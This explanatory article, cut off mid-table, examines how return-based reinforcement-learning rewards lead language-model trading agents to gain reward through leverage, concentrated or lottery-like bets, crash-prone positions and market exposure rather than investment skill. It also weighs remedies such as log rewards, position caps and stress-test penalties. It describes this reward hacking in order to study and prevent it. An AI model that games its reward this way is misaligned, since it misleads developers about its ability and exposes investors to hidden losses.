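# How return-based rewards teach AI models leverage, lottery bets and market exposure instead of investment skill

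## What does it mean to train a model on investment returns?

Training a model on investment returns is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Here, each attempt is an investment decision, such as buying a stock, selling one, or staying in cash. A return-based reward is calculated from the profit or loss that the decision would have made at real market prices. Recent work applies this method to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, because they can take in news stories and company filings along with price data.

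Training a model on investment returns is one of several ways to build an AI trader. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies up to September 2026. Of these, 80 let a system place trades and measured the results in live markets, simulations or replays of past prices (backtests). Some of these systems adapt only through what developers put in the prompt. Others imitate example answers, split the work among cooperating models, or learn from rewards.

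### The training loop

To create a training task, the developer picks a historical date and writes a prompt using only information an investor could have found by then. Later information, such as a headline from the following week, would give away the answer. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defined each task by a stock, a decision date and a horizon of 1 to 126 trading days, and gave the model tools that returned only the prices, indicators and news available by that date.

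Hiding later documents doesn't help much if the model already read them during its original training. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022, without giving it any data. The model's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (1 would be a perfect ordering). In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training only on events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff.

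The model then writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to the same prompt. The rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. One may argue for a bank stock, another for a chipmaker, and another for holding cash. *FinSMART* (2026), a system that reads financial news for trading signals, uses eight rollouts per prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used sixteen for mathematics and coding problems.

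A program then calculates the reward by looking up what prices did after the decision date and working out how each rollout would have fared. In *FinWorld* (2025), an open-source platform for financial AI research, the reward for a buy, hold or sell action is the realized trading return or a risk-adjusted version of it. In *Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the main part of the reward is a portfolio's return in excess of its benchmark over a short holding period, such as five days. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the ten-day return in excess of the index, minus trading costs.

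Last comes the update. Many of these projects use group-relative training, or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. It grades on a curve. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four rollouts earn +6, +2, 0 and −4 percent. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 3.6, so the advantages are roughly +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. The update makes the first two rollouts more probable and the other two less probable. If the 0% rollout stayed in cash, it becomes less probable even though it lost nothing. Every word of a rollout carries the same advantage, so when a trade profits, the update also strengthens the reasoning that preceded it, whether or not that reasoning contributed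 to the profit. A cap on the size of each step and a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model keep the changes gradual.

Anything that shifts all the rewards in a group by the same amount has no effect on the advantages. If every rollout in the example had earned ten points less, the advantages would be the same. The scale of the rewards has no effect either, so returns of 0.06, 0.02, 0 and −0.04 percent would produce the same advantages and push the model just as strongly.

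This matters more for trading than for mathematics. With right-or-wrong rewards, many groups produce no update because all their answers get the same score. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that this happens to 43% of groups when each has eight rollouts with a 10% chance of success. Returns almost never tie, so nearly every group of trades produces an update, and the formula does not separate differences due to better analysis from those due to luck. Luck should average out over many prompts if the prompts are reasonably independent, but tasks from the same few months of market history are not.

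Other methods may work better than GRPO here. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's forecasting score only from 40.7 to 41.4. A version of the older PPO method, which trains a second component to predict the future reward at each step of the investigation, reached 47.0.

### Why developers reach for returns

Reinforcement learning has had some of its clearest successes with language models on tasks where a program can check the answer. The first model in *DeepSeek-R1* was rewarded for a correct final answer and a tidy format, and its score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its developers did not have another neural network grade the reasoning tasks because they had observed that such graders invite reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to raise its reward that don't serve the reward's purpose.

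Prices look like the closest thing finance has to an answer key. Turtel and colleagues write that "time creates free supervision," because the outcome eventually arrives and nobody has to be paid to label it. The 500 stocks and eight horizons that Guo and colleagues used would yield about a million possible tasks from one year of trading days, though they kept only 3,807 for training, after screening for cases where the evidence at the time supported what happened next. Jiang and colleagues describe their reward as "objective market feedback" that replaces subjective human preferences.

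Expert labels are more expensive than labels computed from market outcomes. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, wanted to train on written investment arguments, but noted that the ground truth for these is often ambiguous, unavailable or too costly to produce. So they automatically generated labels from volatility-adjusted market outcomes, on a five-step scale from strong sell to strong buy.

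The main alternative is to grade the analysis itself. Experts can't read thousands of rollouts, so developers usually record their judgement once and have a model apply it. Bansal and colleagues, who work at the fund manager Vanguard, had subject experts grade about 100 examples and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria and checked it against human grades they had held back. A judge model then applied the rubric throughout training, alongside an automatic measure. Their task was rewriting search queries for document retrieval, which is much narrower than judging whether a company is worth buying.

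Turtel and colleagues object that a judge model only re-evaluates the information the trained model already had, so the judge's own biases carry over into the reward. A realized outcome adds outside evidence, but it is weak evidence of how good the reasoning was. A careful analysis can lose money over ten days and a careless one can make it, and *FinSMART* treats the size of a market-derived reward as, on its own, "a weak learning signal". Developers who choose returns over a judge's grades therefore gain information about what happened but give up a more direct assessment of the reasoning.

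A middle course is to reward forecasts. Turtel and colleagues have the model state a probability for an event and score it with a rule under which the model does best by reporting its honest estimate. Guo and colleagues score a predicted return by how close it comes to the real one. For a stock that rose 5%, a forecast of +3% earns about 75 points out of 100, and a forecast of −1% earns zero. Both rewards depend on market or world outcomes, but the model places no bet, so it can't increase its reward by betting more. A return-based reward in the strict sense is the profit or loss on a position, which grows with the size of the position.

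### Measuring return and risk

The return on a position is its percentage gain or loss. If $100 becomes $118, the return is 18%. This is the raw return, meaning it isn't adjusted for risk or for the market's movement. The excess return is the raw return minus the return of a benchmark, such as a stock index, over the same period. If the index gained 12%, the excess return is 6 percentage points.

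Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, usually stated per year. It grows with the square root of time, so a stock whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% has an annual volatility of about 16%. Drawdown is the fall in a portfolio's value from its previous peak, and it can be severe even in a year with a good return. A fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies returned 17.2% over 2020, by Wang's figures, but at its low that March was 33.7% below its previous peak.

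The Sharpe ratio is average return above the risk-free rate (what cash earns), divided by volatility. With cash paying 4%, a portfolio that returns 18% at a volatility of 17.5% has a Sharpe ratio of 14/17.5, or 0.8. A market that returns 12% at a volatility of 10% also has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8. The portfolio earned more than the market by taking proportionately more risk.

Leverage means holding positions worth more than one's own capital, by borrowing or using derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else). Before interest, an investor with $100 who borrows $100 more and buys $200 of stock gains 20% if the stock rises 10% and loses 20% if it falls 10%.

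Market beta is the percentage a position tends to move when the whole market moves by one percent. An index fund has a beta of 1, or 2 if half the money used to buy it is borrowed. Stocks also move together because they share narrower traits, such as small size. A shared trait that explains part of these stocks' returns is called a style factor. Another style factor is momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. The strategy of buying those winners is also called momentum.

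### Taking a return apart

Alpha is the return left after accounting for market beta and style factors. Suppose the portfolio that gained 18% while the market gained 12% had a beta of 1.3 and leaned toward recent winners, with an exposure of 0.5 to a momentum factor that returned 4%.

| Source of return | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 1.3 × 12 | 15.6 |
| Style factors | 0.5 × 4 | 2.0 |
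| Selection (alpha) | what remains | 0.4 |
| Total | | 18.0 |

Almost all of the 6-point excess return came from holding more market risk than the index and from a portfolio tilt that anyone could have copied, though it looked like good stock picking.

The remainder is sensitive to the interest rate on cash and the choice of factors. The table sets the interest on cash to zero, but the usual calculation uses returns above cash. If cash pays 4%, the portfolio's return above cash is 14 points, of which the market explains 1.3 × 8, or 10.4, and styles explain 2.0, leaving an alpha of 1.6. Wang regresses each trading agent's daily returns on four factors (the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum), while *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a common market component and nine style factors, including volatility. In a year when volatile stocks did well, a portfolio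 full of them could show alpha by the first method and a style tilt by the second.

Estimates of alpha are also noisy. In Wang's tests, alpha estimated from about a year of daily returns had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of around 14 points or more would have been clearly distinguishable from zero. Both 0.4 and 1.6 are far below that. Even careful analysis of one year's return therefore gives little evidence of how skilled the decision-maker was.

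### What counts as skill

Zhu and colleagues ask whether an agent's returns reflect "transferable investment skill". Transferable skill means making decisions that would keep adding value after exposures are removed and conditions change. Cutting market exposure ahead of a fall counts if it works more often than chance, but having a high beta in a good year does not. In a year when the market falls 12% and momentum loses 4%, the same exposures would subtract 17.6 points from the example portfolio's return. The 0.4 points from selection should still be there if they were real. Alpha is the usual, though imperfect, estimate of skill.

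A model in training can raise a return-based reward without learning any investment skill, a problem researchers often call Goodhart's law. It can use leverage, which multiplies the gain on any position that happens to rise. It can make lottery-like bets that occasionally pay off hugely, or crash-prone bets that earn steady returns until a rare, very large loss. It can also take on a lot of market exposure while the market is rising.

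## Why does rewarding raw return favour leverage and concentrated bets?

Leverage raises a return-based reward because expected return grows in a straight line with the size of a position. Suppose cash pays *r*, a stock has an expected return of *μ*, and an investor puts a fraction *f* of their capital into the stock, borrowing at the cash rate if *f* is above 1. The expected return on the capital is

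$$E[R] = r + f(\mu - r)$$

As long as the stock's expected return *μ* is higher than the cash rate *r*, each additional unit of leverage *f* adds the same amount, *μ* − *r*, to the portfolio's expected return. If cash pays 4% and the stock has an expected return of 9%, an investor without debt expects 9%, one with double leverage expects 14%, and one with tenfold leverage expects 54%. Tenfold leverage also makes the portfolio ten times as volatile, but the formula doesn't include volatility, so the position with the highest expected reward is the largest one the rules allow.

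The same reasoning favours concentration. A portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of its assets' expected returns, so it is highest when all the money is in the asset with the highest expected return. If one stock has an expected return of 9.1% and fifty others have 9%, a model rewarded for raw return maximises its expected reward by putting everything into the first. Spreading the money across all of them would lower the expected return by about 0.1 percentage points and remove much of the risk from any single company failing, but a raw-return reward doesn't account for risk.

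In practice the model won't know which stock is best. Huang, Jia and Zhou (2024) point out in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* that expected returns are notoriously hard to estimate. A model that bets everything on the stock with the highest estimate is therefore often betting on one whose return it has overestimated.

### Twenty bets at 55%

The standard analysis of how much to bet comes from Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), which describes a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can bet on them at even money. If the tips are right 55% of the time, each dollar staked brings back $1.10 on average, so the gambler maximizes expected wealth by staking everything on every bet. After 20 bets, expected wealth is 1.1²⁰, or 6.7 times the starting amount.

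But the gambler goes broke unless all 20 bets win, and the chance of that is 0.55²⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all win, the money doubles 20 times and the gambler ends up with about a million times the starting amount. This one outcome accounts for the whole expected value of 6.7.

Kelly looked instead for the stake that makes capital grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler bets a fraction *ℓ* of current capital and wins with probability *q*, the long-run growth rate per bet is

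$$G = q \log(1+\ell) + (1-q)\log(1-\ell)$$

This is highest at *ℓ* = 2*q* − 1, which means staking 10% of capital on a bet with a 55% chance of winning. Capital then grows by about 0.5% per bet.

| Stake | Expected wealth after 20 bets | Median wealth after 20 bets | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.11 | +0.5% |
| 20% | 1.49 | 1.00 | about 0 |
| 50% | 2.65 | 0.17 | −8.5% |
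| 100% | 6.73 | 0 | ruin |

Starting wealth is 1 in each row. As the stake rises above 10%, expected wealth keeps rising but long-run growth falls. A gambler who stakes half their money each time will usually lose most of it over a series of bets, even though each bet is favourable.

The pattern holds well beyond coin flips. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) studies investors who maximize expected utility, where utility measures how much each level of wealth is worth to them. Over a long horizon, very unlikely sequences of good or bad years generally determine their choices. If they are only moderately averse to risk, unusually lucky sequences matter most, and hopes of extraordinary wealth lead to choices that "almost surely disappoint", yet a raw-return reward lacks even that moderate risk aversion.

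### Why one-shot tasks hide the problem

A model that trains on separate decisions starts each of those 20 bets with fresh capital, and the program calculates the return on each one separately. If the model stakes everything each time and wins 11 of the 20, its rewards are eleven gains of 100% and nine losses of 100%, which average +10%. A real account making the same bets would hit zero at the first loss, which has a 70% chance of coming within the first two bets.

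Kelly described nearly the same situation at the end of his paper. A gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the event with the highest expected payoff, and in the long run he will get ahead of anyone who divides it differently. So a model that learns to bet everything in one-shot tasks has learned the right strategy for those tasks, but that strategy becomes a problem when the model manages an account in which gains and losses compound.

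*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* describes this as the difference between averaging winnings over many parallel gambles and following one account through time. People seem to respond to the difference. In the experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, participants chose roughly as if they valued the logarithm of wealth when gambles multiplied their money, and moved toward valuing each dollar equally when gambles added or subtracted fixed amounts. One-shot tasks train a model only on additive gambles.

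Longer tasks would almost certainly teach the model to bet less, even though staking everything would still have the highest expected reward. If each rollout covered all 20 bets and the reward were the final return, only about one in 156,000 rollouts that staked everything each time would survive, so training on that strategy would almost certainly produce only total losses. In one-shot tasks the same strategy succeeds 55% of the time, so it is often rewarded.

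### Paying the logarithm of the return

An obvious remedy is to replace the return *R* with log(1 + *R*). A total loss then scores minus infinity, so no possible gain can justify risking one. Logarithms also add across bets, so the rewards from separate tasks sum to the log growth of one account that went through all of them in turn. The reward therefore reflects compounding without any change to the tasks. Kelly used the logarithm because of this additivity, and he stressed that his reason had nothing to do with how much the gambler valued money.

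Group-relative training can undo much of the benefit, however. Take four rollouts that make the same 55% bet with stakes of 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, and apply the advantage formula to winning and losing groups in proportion to how often they occur:

| Stake | Expected log return | Average advantage, raw return | Average advantage, log return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.005 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| 30% | −0.016 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
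| 60% | −0.154 | +0.04 | +0.28 |
| 90% | −0.683 | +0.14 | 0.00 |

With raw returns, the updates favour the largest stake, as expected. With log returns, they favour a 60% stake, even though the 10% stake has the highest log reward, because the formula divides by the spread of rewards within each group. Log rewards are about four times as spread out in a losing group as in a winning one, so the division shrinks the large losses that should have discouraged large stakes. If the developer drops the division and only subtracts the group's mean, the average advantages rank the stakes correctly. A developer who switches to log returns but leaves the rest of the training method alone may get much less protection than the theory predicts.

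Even a log reward that works as intended allows a lot of leverage. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, worked out how an investor should divide money between cash and a risky asset when prices move smoothly and the investor can adjust the mix continuously. The best fraction to hold in the risky asset is

$$f^* = \frac{\mu - r}{\gamma \sigma^2}$$

where *σ* is the asset's volatility and *γ* measures the investor's aversion to risk. Log utility is the case *γ* = 1. If the stock market returns 5 percentage points more than cash and has a volatility of 16%, the answer is 0.05/0.0256, or about 1.95.

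A model could therefore maximize its log reward by buying an index fund with almost half the money borrowed, without an opinion about any company. The account's long-run growth above cash is *f*(*μ* − *r*) − *f*²*σ*²/2, which rises from 3.7% a year without leverage to 4.9% at the optimum, while volatility rises from 16% to 31%. If the index gradually halved, the account would lose about three quarters of its value.

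The formula is also very sensitive to market conditions in the training data. If the market returns 12% with a volatility of 10% while cash pays 4%, as in the earlier Sharpe ratio example, the log-optimal leverage is 8. At that level, a sudden fall of 12.5% would wipe out the account. The logarithmic reward penalises such a loss only if one occurs in training.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that the logarithm has no special status as a measure of what investors want. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971, reprinted 2011), he rejected the idea that maximizing average log wealth comes close to maximizing expected utility for everyone who invests for long enough. He accepted in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011) that someone who follows Kelly's rule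 will almost certainly end up richer and, over enough bets, "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But he didn't think this was a reason to change his tastes. A small chance of ending up very poor may matter more to an investor than a large chance of finishing ahead.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing*, Ziemba (2016) defends Kelly's rule but agrees with Samuelson on the theory. His simulations show how widely a Kelly bettor's results can vary. A bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14% of the stake, and never borrows. Over 1,000 repetitions, the Kelly bettor's median final wealth was $17,269, and 166 runs ended above $100,000. The worst run ended with $18. Betting half the Kelly amount lowered the median to $8,043, but raised the worst result to $145 and the share of runs that finished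 ahead from 87% to 95%.

*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows that Kelly's rule can also take a long time to beat other strategies, especially when the bets are risky. For the 55% bet, the gambler needs roughly 1,100 bets at the Kelly stake to have a 95% chance of being in profit.

Samuelson's point implies that a developer who chooses the logarithm as a reward is choosing a rather bold risk preference. A more cautious developer can use the reward −1/(1 + *R*), which corresponds to *γ* = 2 and roughly to half-Kelly betting. With the same 5% premium and 16% volatility, the best position falls to 0.98 times the investor's capital, which requires no leverage. At *γ* = 3, the value that the investment firm Elm Wealth (2017) uses in a worked example, it falls to 0.65. These rewards make the model more careful, but it can still earn them by holding the index.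 A Sharpe-based reward removes the direct gain from leverage, though it has weaknesses of its own.

### Capping leverage and position size

The other remedy is to leave the reward alone and forbid large positions. The program that carries out the trades can reject any order that would raise the account's total holdings above, say, 100% of its capital, or put more than 5% into one stock. If the account also can't sell short (bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares), it can't lose more than it has, and one bankrupt company costs it at most 5%. These limits hold even when the reward is badly designed or the model's estimates are wrong, which is a big advantage over adjusting the reward.

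Caps on leverage and position size don't change what the reward favours. Expected return is linear in position size, so the best position is at the limit. If the developer lowers the maximum leverage from 3 to 2, the optimum also drops to 2. With a 5% limit per stock and no borrowing, the best portfolio puts 5% into each of the 20 stocks with the highest expected returns, so it is only as diversified as the cap requires. Position sizes also stop reflecting the model's confidence, since its best idea and its twentieth-best both get 5%.

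In practice, trading systems have not always used as much leverage as they were allowed. Huang and colleagues ran older reinforcement-learning methods with no leverage limit. In each of 100 experiments, they picked ten stocks at random from S&P 500 companies that had been listed for a long time, trained on data from the 1990s and tested on data from 2000 to 2020. They measured gross exposure, the combined size of all long and short positions as a percentage of capital. DDPG is a general-purpose algorithm for choosing actions on a continuous scale, such as portfolio weights, and CTRL is the method Huang and colleagues developed.

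| Method | Runs that went bankrupt | Average gross exposure | Maximum gross exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 1% | 157% | 532% |
| PPO | 0% | 96% | 296% |
| CTRL | 0% | 102% | 124% |

DDPG at times held positions worth more than five times its capital, but only one of its runs went bankrupt. A method that doesn't use reinforcement learning had a far higher bankruptcy rate, 39%. It estimates each stock's expected return from the previous ten years and plugs the estimates into a formula for the best portfolio, so errors in the estimates lead directly to oversized positions.

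These results are weak evidence about raw-return rewards. Huang and colleagues describe DDPG and PPO but do not specify the reward for either. CTRL minimized variance around a target return of 15% a year, so its objective did not reward taking more risk once the expected return met the target. Some current language-model agents have also left a margin account unused, but most of them were never trained on returns.

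An earlier version of the same study better illustrates what a cap can do. It compared two pretrained versions of CTRL that rebalanced daily, only one of which could borrow. The version that could borrow returned 15.0% a year with a volatility of 46% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.33. The other returned 13.1% with a volatility of 22% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.57. Most investors would prefer the version that couldn't borrow, but a raw-return reward would rank it lower.

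When borrowing is banned, a model can still buy stocks with high market betas as a substitute for leverage. In the standard capital asset pricing model, a stock's expected return above cash is its beta times the market's. If the market earns 5 points more than cash, a stock with a beta of 1.6 should earn 8 points more, the same as an index fund with 1.6 times leverage. A model trained to maximise expected return without borrowing will therefore fill its portfolio with high-beta stocks.

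Adding a log reward to the borrowing ban solves only part of the problem. It would steer the model away from a single stock with a beta of 1.6 and a volatility of 40%, because half the stock's variance cancels its entire 8-point premium, leaving long-run growth no higher than that of cash. But a diversified basket of such stocks, with a volatility of about 26%, would grow 4.6% a year faster than cash, compared with 3.7% for the index, so the model would still earn more for taking extra market risk.

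A developer can limit the portfolio's beta directly if the estimates of beta are good enough. The limits also have to include the leverage inside options and leveraged index funds, which can multiply market exposure even when the account borrows nothing.

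## Why do lottery-like and crash-prone positions earn high rewards?

Volatility alone does not raise the average reward when the reward is based on raw return. A trade that gains 3% or loses 1% with equal probability has an expected return of 1%, and so does one that gains 21% or loses 19%. Over enough training tasks, the two trades earn the same average reward. When this kind of reward teaches a model to use leverage, the extra volatility is only a side effect.

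In practice, training only approximately maximises expected return. Developers pick the best performers from a pool of candidates, some rewards give gains more weight than losses, and price histories are too short to contain every rare disaster. Any of these can make a volatile or crash-prone position score better than a steadier one with the same expected return.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose 100 candidates each pick a stock without any skill, so every pick has an expected return of zero. If the picks are independent and their returns follow a bell curve, the best return will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The winner gains about 5% if volatility over the holding period is 2%, but about 20% if it is 8%, and so looks like a much better investor in the second case.

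When a pool mixes candidates with low and high volatility, the more volatile ones usually win. If 90 candidates have a volatility of 2% and ten have a volatility of 8%, one of the ten finishes first about 95% of the time. Even a skilled candidate may not beat them. A candidate with an expected return of 10% and a volatility of 2% would finish ahead of 99 unskilled candidates with 8% volatility in fewer than one contest in 500.

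A developer can run this kind of contest without meaning to, for example by releasing the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one stage of training) with the highest return on past data. Developers also commonly sample several rollouts per prompt, keep the best one and train the model to imitate it. The best of eight is about 1.4 standard deviations above average, which is 2.8% at the lower volatility and 11.4% at the higher one. Leaderboards that rank trading agents by return have the same bias.

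When a group's average reward is subtracted, the update weakens a rollout far below the average as much as it strengthens one equally far above it, so the contest is not winner-take-all. Training only on the winning rollouts removes this balance because the losing ones no longer affect the update.

Candidates' returns often move together, which makes the winner's lead smaller. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024) found an average absolute correlation of 0.41 between competitors' returns in M6, a year-long forecasting and investment contest. Among randomly chosen portfolios that never bet on a fall, the figure was 0.87. With 100 candidates, the best would beat the group's average by about 2.5 standard deviations if their returns were uncorrelated, 1.9 if every pair had a correlation of 0.41, and 0.9 if every pair had a correlation of 0.87.

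This gives contestants a reason to hold positions their rivals don't. *M6 Investment Challenge* (2024) explains that M6 ranked teams by risk-adjusted return, so teams couldn't improve their chances simply by raising volatility. They could still try to make their returns less correlated with those of other teams, most of which bet mainly on rising prices.

### Payoffs that count gains more than losses

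Some rewards favour volatility even without a contest. If a developer sets the reward for every losing trade to zero, a position with zero expected return and 2% volatility earns an average reward of 0.8%, while one with 8% volatility earns 3.2%. A pass mark can distort the reward even more. If trades that gain more than 5% earn one point and all others earn nothing, the less volatile position earns the point 0.6% of the time and the more volatile one 27% of the time.

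Mutual fund managers often face payoffs like these. In *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a *strategy+business* magazine article, Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical bonus. Managers in the top quarter of their peer group receive 100% of their base salary, those in the next quarter receive 50%, and those in the bottom half receive nothing. A manager who is below the median late in the year has little to lose by taking more risk. The fund company has a similar incentive, because successful funds attract new money while unsuccessful ones tend to keep the money they already have.

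Economists call this a tournament. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised their volatility more in the second half than funds that were ahead, and the effect grew stronger as investors became more aware of fund performance. *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1997) estimated how strongly investors' money followed returns from 1982 to 1992, then compared funds' holdings in September and December. Managers changed their risk in the direction that would attract more money.

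Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that it disappeared when he measured volatility with daily instead of monthly returns. Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, traced the mixed findings to a statistical bias. Sorting funds by mid-year performance also partly sorts them by how much risk they took in the first half, and unusual risk levels tend to drift back toward normal. After correcting for this, he still found that lagging funds took more risk. But *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* finds that they stopped doing so after 2000, when investors' money no longer flowed as disproportionately to top performers.

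*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) uses a model to show why a contest can encourage risk before anyone has fallen behind. Equally able managers choose how much risk to take in each of two periods, and only the one with the highest total return wins a prize. Extra risk doesn't change anyone's expected return. If there are at least three managers, they all take the maximum risk in the first period. In the second, the leader switches to the minimum if the lead is large enough, while everyone else stays at the maximum.

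The fund data from 1999 to 2022 support only part of this model. Leading funds cut their annual volatility in the second half of the year by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle. But funds at the bottom also cut theirs, by 0.34 points, which the model doesn't predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers of the bottom funds may have feared being fired.

Hedge funds show a different pattern. In *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, Andrews and Gadgil (2024) used confidential regulatory filings covering 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022 and found that both the best and the worst performers at mid-year raised their volatility relative to their peers. The average gap between the bottom and top funds was only about 0.2%. There was some evidence that the worst performers borrowed more. Funds that already borrowed shifted their risk less than others, which fits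 the idea that lenders restrain them.

This evidence is only a rough guide to how a trained model would behave. A model can't be fired, so it lacks one reason for restraint unless the developer builds an equivalent penalty into the reward. But most training tasks end after one decision, so the model also has no mid-year ranking to react to. The closest parallel is the first period of Chen and colleagues' contest model, in which every contestant takes the maximum risk because only the winner matters.

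### Crash-prone positions and clean records

A position with a small chance of a huge loss can look safe for years. For example, a position with a 99% chance of gaining 1% each month and a 1% chance of losing 99% has an expected monthly return of zero (0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 99%). Yet in 89% of years it has no losing month and gains 12.7%. The opposite position is like a lottery ticket, usually losing 1% and occasionally gaining 99%.

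| | Crash-prone position | Lottery-like position |
|---|---|---|
| Return in 99% of months | +1% | −1% |
| Return in 1% of months | −99% | +99% |
| Expected monthly return | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that a year contains no rare month | 89% | 89% |
| Best result among 100 independent positions in one month | +1%, almost always | +99%, 63% of the time |

Short histories and selection therefore favour opposite kinds of position. A developer who trains on one year of data will usually reinforce crash-prone positions and discourage lottery-like ones. A developer who picks the best of 100 independent results from a single month will tend to pick a lottery-like position that happened to pay off.

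Every rollout for a given date faces the same market outcome, so sampling more rollouts doesn't make up for a short history. To have a 95% chance of including at least one crash, the training data would need to cover 298 independent months, or nearly 25 years. Adding assets helps if their crashes are independent, but many crash-prone positions crash together in a market panic.

Selling put options is the classic example of a crash-prone position. A put option pays its buyer if a price falls below a set level, so the seller usually keeps a small premium but occasionally pays out a large sum. A model that can trade only ordinary shares can still take milder versions of this risk. For example, it can buy shares in a takeover target just below the agreed price, gaining a little if the deal closes but losing a lot if it collapses.

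Foster and Young (2007) showed in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can, with a probability they calculate, copy any skilled manager's record of excess returns without knowing how the skilled manager earned it.

For example, a fund manager with $100 in cash might want to report a 10% gain. The manager sells options that will pay out $110 in total if a stock index ends the day below some level, and chooses the level so that buyers will pay $10 for them. The fund now holds $110, exactly enough to cover the payout. If the index ends the day at or above that level, the options expire and the fund has gained 10%, ignoring interest. Otherwise it loses everything.

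The price of the options limits the chance of ruin. Buyers pay $10 for a possible $110, which corresponds to a 9.1% chance of a payout. The true chance is no higher than that, provided stocks have a higher expected return than cash, because standard option prices assume that the index grows only at the cash rate. The fund therefore survives with a probability of at least 1/1.1, or 90.9%. If *x*ₜ is the factor by which the manager wants to beat the benchmark in year *t*, the chance of producing the whole record is

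$$P \geq \frac{1}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T}$$

For ten years of 10% excess returns, this is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%.

This can be very profitable for the manager. Many hedge funds charge an annual fee of about 2% of assets plus 20% of profits above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculated that a manager without skill who ran a $100 million fund, with a cash rate of 5% and a target of 10% excess returns, could expect to collect more than $40 million over ten years. A manager who really earned those returns would collect more than $80 million.

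They also examined common proposals for fixing the incentives:

- **High-water marks** pay a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. The mimic's fund grows every year until it crashes, so it keeps meeting this condition.
- **Delayed bonuses** do little to deter a patient manager who doesn't mind risk. In the same example, a fund that survives ten years has grown to $352 million and pays a final bonus of $43.3 million. With a 38.6% chance of surviving that long, a manager without skill can still expect about $16.7 million, plus the annual fees collected along the way.
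- **A required stake in the fund** exposes managers to some of the losses, but those without skill still expect to earn the same fraction of what skilled managers earn.
- **Penalties for losses** require managers to set money aside in advance. Skilled managers give up more by doing this, because they could have invested that money well themselves. Any penalty that deters unskilled managers who don't mind risk therefore deters skilled ones too.

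The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers "solely on the basis of their returns histories".

The result applies differently to training a model. A model has no money of its own and can't decline to take part, so the developer can subtract the full loss after any crash. Over a long enough history, a crash-prone position with zero expected return would then earn an average reward of zero. But if the training data contain no crash, any formula that uses only returns gives the same score to a skilled investor and a mimic with the same returns.

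A model can learn to take these positions without deceiving anyone or understanding the risk, because training reinforces whatever made money in the sample. Foster and Young note that investors suffer about equally whether a manager is a con artist or mistakes luck for skill.

Hedge fund investors often see only a fund's gains and losses, but a developer's training program has a record of every position. It can estimate how much each would lose if, for example, the market fell by 20%, and reduce the reward accordingly, even if no such fall appears in the data. The estimate could be wrong, and a model might learn to exploit its errors, but it adds information that the returns alone don't contain.

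### How group-relative training can reward a losing position

Group-relative training can favour a crash-prone position even when the data include its losses at their true frequency, because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. The same step made log rewards favour overly large stakes.

In a hypothetical example, half the rollouts in every group buy a position and half stay in cash, which earns nothing. The position gains 1% in 90% of periods and loses 12% in the other 10%, so it loses 0.3% on average.

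| Outcome | Frequency | Return on the position | Its advantage, with division | Its advantage, without division (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | +1% | +1 | +0.5 |
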